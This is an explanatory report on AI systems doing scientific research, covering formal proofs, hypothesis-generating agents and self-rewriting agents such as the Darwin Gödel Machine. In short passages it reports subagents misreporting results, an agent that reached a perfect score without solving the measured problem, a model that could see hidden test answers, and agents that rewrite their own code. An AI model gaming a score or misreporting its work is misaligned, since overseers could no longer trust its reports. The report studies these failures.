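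In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object, which is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November five outside physicists who had compared the Lean code with the problem said they were satisfied. They also said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. OpenAI had not yet released that proof.

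The most extreme example so far is a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November after working with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it, so all of them would have to miss an error for the proof to be wrong. Alpöge still doesn't fully understand the argument. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, had hoped to learn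 why the hypothesis is true.

Lean cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten further results with Lean proofs, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Those proofs can be valid and still contain less new mathematics than the announcement implied. Mathematicians must also judge whether a theorem matters, as Bloom did when he left out more than 500 open problems.

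### Whether evolutionary search is still needed

Reasoning models can produce general proofs, which evolutionary search rarely does. Only 78 of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs, whereas AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are nearly all constructions. In matrix multiplication, for example, AlphaEvolve found an explicit 4×4 method that gives an exponent of about 2.792. According to thezvi, one of OpenAI's manuscripts claims an exponent of 2.25, though nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

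Evolutionary search and reasoning models compete directly at finding constructions. GPT-6 Pro improved a Ramsey bound, and GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 with a counterexample in all six attempts. A reasoning agent can also write a numerical search, run it and improve it, which is much of what AlphaEvolve does. Evolutionary search may therefore lose some of its advantage on small mathematical objects. There is no good test of this yet, because nobody has given both methods the same model, problems and budget. The published costs don't settle the question either, because the Zarankiewicz cases, which cost $15 to $30 each, were probably much easier than Bloom's selection of Erdős problems.

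Evolutionary search has a clearer role where a program can measure quality but there is no theorem to prove. For example, no formal proof could establish that a scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, because that depends on the jobs people submit and has to be measured. A graded score also lets a search build on gains too small to suggest any new idea.

The methods can also work in sequence, as AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and AlphaProof did on Kakeya sets. People can instead direct the work. In May 2026, Google introduced its AI co-mathematician, a system for working with mathematicians. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps.

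## Research whose results no program can score

Finding out whether a drug slows a cancer requires testing it on cells, then on animals, and eventually on patients. A program can't test the drug in a second and return a score. Only experts can judge some other questions, such as whether a research paper contributes anything new. A system working on such questions can still propose ideas, rank them and build on the best, but its scores can't come from a program that tests each idea directly.

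Slow feedback rules out long searches. ShinkaEvolve needed about 150 evaluations to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result. A laboratory that tests one candidate a week would need almost three years to run that many tests, and about 38,000 years to run two million, the number of programs in a FunSearch experiment.

Experiments also give wrong results. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and that an experiment supports 80 per cent of the true ones and, by chance, 5 per cent of the false ones. It will support 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the results that a search built on would be wrong. A program that checks whether a set is a cap set produces no such false positives.

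Developers therefore often have a language model judge the ideas and send only a few to the laboratory. This makes the search practical, but the choice of what to test then depends on the weakest kind of evaluator.

### Google's AI co-scientist

The AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025, applies the evolutionary loop to hypotheses written in ordinary language. A researcher describes a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might work against a type of leukaemia. Different agents, all based on Google's Gemini models, then propose hypotheses, criticise and compare them, and rewrite the better ones. *HypoEvolve* (2026) lists agents for generation, debate, ranking and evolution. The new versions join the originals in a growing pool.

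The ranking comes from a tournament with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If hypothesis A has the rating R_A and hypothesis B has R_B, the expected probability that A wins a comparison is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives A a 76 per cent chance of winning. The ratings then change according to how surprising the result was. If at most 32 points can change hands, A gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

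In the co-scientist's tournament, a language model decides which hypothesis is better, whereas in chess the rules determine the winner. More comparisons make the ratings reflect the model's preferences more precisely, but they add no information about cells or bacteria. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against the related mistake of treating a hypothesis that a laboratory can test as if it were already a discovery.

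Researchers have tested some of the co-scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory. The system proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and scientists reviewed the list and chose which to test. The chosen drugs inhibited tumour activity in leukaemia cell lines. This result is evidence for the system and the scientists together, since the scientists had removed the ideas they considered weak. It also doesn't establish that the drugs would help patients, because many substances harm cancer cells in a dish without doing so.

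The second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The researchers asked for treatments that act on epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. According to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the data in the resulting *Advanced Science* paper came from a single prompt. Drugs aimed at the suggested targets reduced scarring processes in organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory.

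The third test became the best known. Since 2015, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had been studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. They concluded that these pieces take tails from bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and use them to enter new cells. The co-scientist proposed the same hypothesis in two days.

The co-scientist's two days and the group's ten years aren't directly comparable, because the group spent those years on experiments as well as on the idea, and the co-scientist did no experiments. Penadés also chose the question to test the system. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, he said his group realised it had to give the system questions the group had already explored. This was a sensible test because the group could recognise the right answer, but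 it means that people had already found a question worth asking.

There is also a dispute over how much of the answer was already in print. The blog post *Google AI* (ArnoldIT, 2025) quotes a New Scientist report that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team containing a version of the hypothesis. The paper described how the pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, but the team then believed that the virus had to be infecting the same cell. The team later found that the pieces of DNA can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

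The co-scientist therefore had most of the answer and supplied the last step. That step may have been easier for a system that didn't start from the researchers' assumption about where the tails come from. It was still useful, since specialists had taken years to get past that assumption, but it is a much smaller achievement than solving a decade-old problem from scratch.

One of the system's four other hypotheses might provide a better test. Penadés said that all four made sense and that his group had never thought of one of them. *sparks of original thought*, a forum thread, quotes him as saying that the group was now working on that one. Nobody knew in advance whether it was correct, so a successful experiment would be stronger evidence about the system than the match with earlier work.

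ArnoldIT also repeats a critic's claim that researchers had already studied the liver drugs as treatments for fibrosis. If this second-hand claim is right, the organoid experiments support an old idea and show little about the system's ability to find new ones.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 19 May that the latest version of the research had appeared in *Nature* and that individual researchers would get access through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

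### Papers by the AI Scientist

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, introduced in 2024, generates an idea for machine learning research, runs the experiments, analyses the results and writes the paper. It needs no laboratory because the experiments are programs, but the quality of the paper is hard to score.

The first version relied on templates, working programs that people had written for particular research areas. The second version, from 2025, replaces them with a tree search. The search might start with several simple programs that test an idea, extend the ones that run and give useful results, and abandon branches that keep failing. The tree resembles an evolutionary archive, but a single experiment doesn't yield a score for the whole paper.

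Both versions use a language model to review the finished manuscript. Smith objects that such a reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote the manuscript. A paper can then pass review because both models rate the same weak argument as strong.

Sakana AI sent papers by the second version to human reviewers for an outside judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three manuscripts went through double-blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

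But peer review is a noisy measure. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If three weak papers each had a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about 66 per cent of the time.

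Kirgis and colleagues add that generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit many and report only the acceptances. Sakana AI did disclose that two of its three papers fell short of acceptance. The experiment shows that the system can produce a paper that some reviewers consider good enough for a workshop, but not how often the system can do so. It also doesn't show whether the paper's findings are correct, because reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments.

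Zochi, a system from the company Intology, later had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers, so the acceptance partly reflects their work.

### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, feeds laboratory results back into the search. One group of agents reads the literature and proposes hypotheses and experiments. People carry out the experiments, another agent analyses the data, and Robin uses the analysis to revise its hypotheses. The paper about Robin appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

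Robin's main result is the suggestion that ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for another eye disease, could treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Smith describes this as the first therapeutic candidate generated by agents and validated in cell culture. As with the leukaemia drugs, a good result in cells justifies further tests but does not yet show that the drug works in patients. But Robin had to take real measurements into account along the way, whereas the co-scientist's tournament can run entirely on a model's assessments.

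Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, works with datasets that scientists give it. In a run of up to 12 hours, it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers, then writes a report that cites the code or paper behind each statement. Its developers asked independent scientists to check a sample of these statements, and the scientists judged 79.4 per cent accurate. The share was about 86 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 58 per cent for those that interpreted the results.

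Interpretation usually matters most to a reader. Errors also add up when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five, each with an independent 79.4 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only about 32 per cent of the time. A scientist who uses such a report therefore has to check the chain of reasoning, which uses up some of the time saved. Kosmos's developers present seven discoveries, of which three match earlier human findings that Kosmos did not look up during its runs and four are new.

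### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted better judges than conference reviewers, who have only a few hours to spend on a paper. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade its work. These researchers had spent months on the question. Because the papers were not yet public, the agent couldn't find the researchers' answers online or remember them from training.

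One question was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how well developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector for distribution shift, which occurs when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The detector had to work for a type of model that makes predictions from tables.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for graphics processors. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Its instructions contained no hints about promising approaches.

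The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, got crashed machines working again, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did not help with the research. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

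The original authors nevertheless gave the personas paper 2 points out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both of which are clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early ideas, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and drew conclusions too soon. The detector agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Six failed attempts don't prove that a detector is impossible, and weak tests might have missed a method that works.

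The personas agent made the opposite mistake. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, got some positive results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. It later dropped its main positive claim. David Africa, who graded the paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time it discarded one.

The AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human graders found, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, rather than redesigning the experiments or starting again. They also gave serious and minor objections about equal weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

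Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the AI reviews, because a reliable judge of research could help train better research agents. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Testing whether it can tell good research from bad would require giving it good papers too.

A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the choice of model and agent software probably doesn't explain them. This agent did find a real dataset with a distribution shift, which was an improvement. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

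The failures don't look like attempts to exploit the evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a paper more attractive. Agents doing delegated work misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. The graders did find one result about personas interesting. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

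Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some members of the core team are known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which they disclose. But bias is unlikely to account for scores this low. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review, and six failed detectors clearly don't prove a general impossibility. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not instead report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

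### The enzyme system that Anthropic credited to Claude

In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a biology group with its own laboratory. On 23 September the company announced its first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene codes for a known enzyme and the other for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic says its researchers gave only the initial instructions and carried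 out the laboratory experiments.

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Earlier studies had identified it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports. Anthropic's claim to novelty concerns the repeats and the additional protein around the enzyme. The company named the whole system ART.

Anyone with the sequences can check that the repeats are there, but what the system does is still unknown. Anthropic's early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but the results appeared in a preprint that other scientists had not yet reviewed. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new way of editing genes.

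A few days later, a University of Copenhagen scientist questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the group's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If the Copenhagen group had already recognised the repeats and the extra protein, Claude was not the first to do so, however it found them. Whether Claude found them independently is a separate question, which depends on whether anything from the group's conversations could have reached the agents, for example through training. The match between the two results can't settle this, because two searches of the same DNA databases might well find the same thing. Amodei said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable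 but distinct system. To settle the question, someone would need records of what the model had been trained on and what the agents had read.

Even if Claude did work independently, the case shows how hard it is to establish novelty in biology, because a literature search cannot find another group's unpublished work.

### Whether hypotheses search better than evolution

Robin and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied are meant to form explanations, test them and learn from the results, whereas an evolutionary search keeps the candidates that score well. Smith's *The Little Scientist* compared the two approaches on a task that a program can score, so that the comparison didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

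The task is to find motifs, short DNA patterns where particular proteins attach. A motif-finding program's score is the probability that it rates a real binding sequence above a decoy. Smith's agent had to write down a hypothesis, predict the score, write the program, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When the agent stopped making progress, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem. On 132 datasets, the resulting program averaged 0.842, compared with 0.803 for the widely used tool STREME, and ran 11 times as fast.

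Smith ran the full procedure ten times, and also ran each version with parts removed or changed ten times. Smith measured the results on the small set of tests that guided the search and on 53 held-out datasets.

| Method | Average best score during the search | Best held-out score | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.803 | 0.877 | 111 million |
| Short prompt with the last attempt | 0.891 | 0.874 | 7 million |
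| 15 independent samples | 0.846 (expected) | 0.876 (best of 197 samples) | about 15 million |
| OpenEvolve | not comparable | 0.862 | not reported |
| CodeEvolve | not comparable | 0.862 | not reported |
| ShinkaEvolve | not comparable | 0.852–0.856 | not reported |

During the search, the full procedure did worse than independent sampling and used about seven times as many tokens. An agent that saw only the problem, the scoring method, a baseline and its last attempt did much better than either. On the held-out data, however, the best programs from these three methods were almost equally good, and those from the evolutionary systems were slightly worse. Smith's experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer either hypotheses or evolution.

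The highest held-out score, 0.882, came from a version of CodeEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with extra text about how to approach the problem. Two repeats with the same set-up scored 0.805 and 0.702, so the top score was probably luck.

The agents' predictions are better evidence than their scores of whether they were learning how the problem works. Agents that had to predict a range for their next result were right only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the version. They were usually too optimistic, and their predictions did not improve during a run, as they should have if the agents were learning. More detailed feedback did help in one comparison. Among agents working without the scientific procedure, those given detailed results for each dataset averaged 0.861, compared with 0.823 for those given less detail.

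Optimizing for the score could also make results worse. In one run, the score that guided the search kept rising while the held-out score fell from 0.844 to 0.699. Smith saw the same problem when he picked the highest-scoring program from a large pool of independent samples, so it can occur without repeated editing.

Smith concludes that language-model agents sample and recombine what they learned in training and don't reason beyond it. That conclusion is too broad to rest on one task, one model (GLM-4.7) and one researcher. He also argues that the short prompt's success supports the design of systems like AlphaEvolve, but an agent that sees only its last attempt lacks an archive like AlphaEvolve's and is closer to hill climbing.

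The result may not hold in a laboratory. Smith's agents could test a new program within minutes, so drawing another sample took little time. When each test takes weeks, careful thought about which experiment to run could matter far more. Smith expects repeated rounds of work to help more in systems like Robin, which get their feedback from real experiments.

### Who did the work

People set the question or the general direction in every case in the table except the AI Scientist's papers. People also did all the laboratory work. The last column lists the strongest support for each result.

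| Case | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiment | Who judged the result | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist, leukaemia | scientists | scientists | a model's tournament, then scientists | tests in cell lines |
| AI co-scientist, liver fibrosis | scientists | scientists | a model's tournament, then scientists | tests in organoids |
| AI co-scientist, bacterial DNA | Penadés's group | Penadés's group, before the test | Penadés's group | the group's own earlier experiments |
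| AI Scientist, second version | the system | the system | workshop reviewers | peer review only |
| Robin | FutureHouse's researchers | people in a laboratory | Robin and the researchers | tests in cell culture |
| Kosmos | scientists who supplied data | Kosmos, by analysing the data | independent scientists | 79.4 per cent of checked statements judged accurate |
| Two unpublished questions | authors of the original papers | the agents | authors of the original papers | nothing, since both papers were rejected |
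| ART enzyme system | Anthropic's researchers, in outline | Anthropic's researchers | the agents and Anthropic | early experiments, function unknown |
| The Little Scientist | Smith | the agent and an evaluator | the evaluator | held-out datasets |

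## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's scaffold is a program, so an evolutionary search can try to improve it like any other program. If the agent also writes the changes to its own scaffold, each better version might be better at producing the next one. This would be recursive self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined machines that design more capable successors. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could write, change and test its own rules of thumb, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

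### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It makes a change only after finding a mathematical proof that the change would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to do at its task. According to *Goedel Machines*, these rewrites are globally optimal within the limits that Kurt Gödel established for formal proof. Because some true statements have no proof, the machine might have to pass up changes that would help.

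Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. If the proposed change is a new tool for running tests, for example, its effect depends on how the model responds to it, and no set of axioms predicts that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool that works well in one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

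The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, replaces the proof with a test. An agent edits its own code, and the system then measures how many programming tasks the new version can solve.

The first agent is a deliberately simple Python program that gives a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. All later agents descend from it, and the archive stores every one that still works.

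To choose a parent, the system gives each agent i in the archive a weight

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(sᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of tasks it solves and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. ShinkaEvolve later used almost the same rule. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves 20 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the selection.

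A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It suggests one general improvement, written as a request to a software developer. The parent changes its own code as requested, and the result is the child. The second model also sees the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could in principle pass on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

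The child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140. A working child enters the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent's ancestry includes two such drops, at iterations 4 and 56.

### The run of 80 iterations

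The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on 200 of these problems rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The benchmark's organisers had reproduced the results of some open-source agents designed by people, and the best of those agents scored 51.0 per cent on the same problems.

A separate run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller.

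The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace an exact passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and used a model to pick the best. These improvements are sensible but not new. AlphaEvolve's model, for example, edits code by replacing exact passages.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

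### How much self-modification contributed

To find out whether it matters that agents edit themselves, Zhang and colleagues had the first agent write every edit in a control run. In code, the difference is one word:

```
full system:     child = parent.modify(parent)
fixed modifier:  child = first_agent.modify(parent)
```

They also ran a version without an archive and one that used hill climbing. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier self-editing agent, SICA, that works much like the hill-climbing version.

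| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Hill climbing | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

With the fixed modifier, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, so more than half of the full system's gain did not depend on the agent getting better at modifying code. Self-modification might account for the remaining 11 and 10 points.

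The result without an archive is weaker evidence for archives than it seems, because in that version each working child replaces its parent even if it is much worse, so one bad edit can spoil all later versions. Hill climbing is a fairer comparison, and the full system beat it by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, no archive design reliably beat hill climbing on mathematical problems. An archive may matter more when a bad edit can damage the agent that makes the edits.

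The comparison also favours the full system because its SWE-bench run cost $22,000, while the runs with a fixed modifier or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system cost about $730 per point gained, and the fixed modifier about $530. Spending more on the fixed modifier might not have closed the gap, because later points are usually harder to gain and its progress tapered off early, but nobody has tested the two with equal budgets.

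Chance may also explain part of the difference. A score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and results also vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times and got an average of 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the lead on Polyglot is unlikely to be due to chance alone. They report no repeats for SWE-bench, where a single run is much more expensive.

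### Other models and other tasks

An evolved scaffold might work only with the model and benchmark used in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing either the model or the benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
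| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did well on Polyglot, which was not used in its search. It scored almost as high there as the agent evolved on Polyglot. This is good evidence that its new tools are useful for programming in general.

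The agent evolved on Polyglot did much worse, beating the first agent by little more than one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues still count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain that small could easily be noise. The search may mostly have found ways around o3-mini's weaknesses. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified first agent raised the score to 32.0 per cent, more than the evolutionary run achieved with o3-mini.

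The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the language model's weights. It also left the benchmark, the diagnosis step, the archive and the rule for choosing parents as people had written them. Zhang and colleagues say an agent could in principle rewrite the exploration procedure or the training code for its own model, but they left both to future work because of the computing required.

### Whether a better programmer is a better self-modifier

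The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their programming scores, on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at improving itself. Its results give this assumption some support. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent wrote every edit. But a child agent that can still edit code isn't necessarily better than its parent, and an agent can score well because of a change that is a poor basis for later improvements.

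*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2025 paper from researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. The system of the same name therefore rates an agent by the combined benchmark results of its descendants, known as its clade.

Suppose agent A solves 45 per cent of the tasks, but its descendants have solved only 30 of the 100 they attempted. Agent B solves 35 per cent, and its descendants have solved 45 of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine is about twice as likely to choose A as B if both have the same number of children, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would nearly always choose B.

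The system chooses which clade to extend by Thompson sampling, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* explains. For each clade, it keeps a probability distribution over possible success rates, which narrows as results come in. It draws one value at random from each distribution and extends the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a draw high enough to be extended.

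A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from the ones it has already tested. The theorem gives a reason for using the measure, but it doesn't guarantee that an estimate based on a few dozen agents is accurate.

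On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat earlier self-improving agents while using less processor time. This suggests that a programming score is an imperfect guide to which agent should write the next edit. Its best agent, evolved with GPT-5-mini, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite when it used GPT-5. The developers call this human-level performance, but they compared the agent with other software, not with human programmers. SWE-bench Lite comes from the same larger collection as SWE-bench Verified, so it tests generality less stringently than a different kind of task would.

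### Unreliable scores

All of these systems have to determine which of two agents is better, which is hard to measure because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent with a true success rate of 40 per cent will often score anywhere between 34 and 46 per cent on a set of 60 tasks.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* includes an experiment on how this noise affects a search. Three methods were used to design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition: ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents. Every scaffold used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and could call it at most ten times per question. Each method selected the scaffold that scored highest on the 30 questions from 2024, with each question asked three times. Gideoni and colleagues then tested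 the selected scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

A majority vote, which needs no search, served as the comparison scaffold. It runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. On the 2025 questions, it outscored the scaffolds found by each of the three search methods. Their scores had dropped by more than 10 points from 2024 to 2025, while the majority vote's had dropped by only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the scaffolds found by search lost more.

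One would expect the larger drop from choosing the best of many noisy scores. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, each with a 40 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, the luckiest would typically score about 52 per cent on 90 independent questions. A search would pick that scaffold, and its score would fall to about 40 per cent on the next test. The real experiment repeated 30 questions instead of using 90 different ones, so the size of the effect would differ. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen scaffolds on the 2024 questions, ten times per question, the scaffolds scored lower than they had during the search.

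More testing helps, but it is expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, at over 20 times the usual cost. They suggest testing every scaffold briefly, then testing the most promising fifth more thoroughly. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a better scaffold than it had at first, but that scaffold only did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which is a much simpler method.

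The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests follow a similar plan, and its transfer results show that noise can't explain everything it found. But its scores also depend on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because human reviewers had selected tasks that could be solved, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found flaws in it. A test that rejects correct solutions, for instance, may reward an agent for matching the test's peculiarities. The flaws affect both the first agent and the evolved one, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on whether the agent improved. Zhang and colleagues also thought that language models had probably seen SWE-bench in training. In a separate run with a different goal, one of their agents got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

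### Letting the system change more of itself

The diagnosis step in the Darwin Gödel Machine is written for programming, which limits the system in other fields. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. During the runs, meta agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

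The researchers tried the system on two tasks at once. It had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance while it learns. During the search the robot had to learn to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations each.

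| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The gains held on papers and a robot task that the search had not used. On the robot task, the evolved agents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

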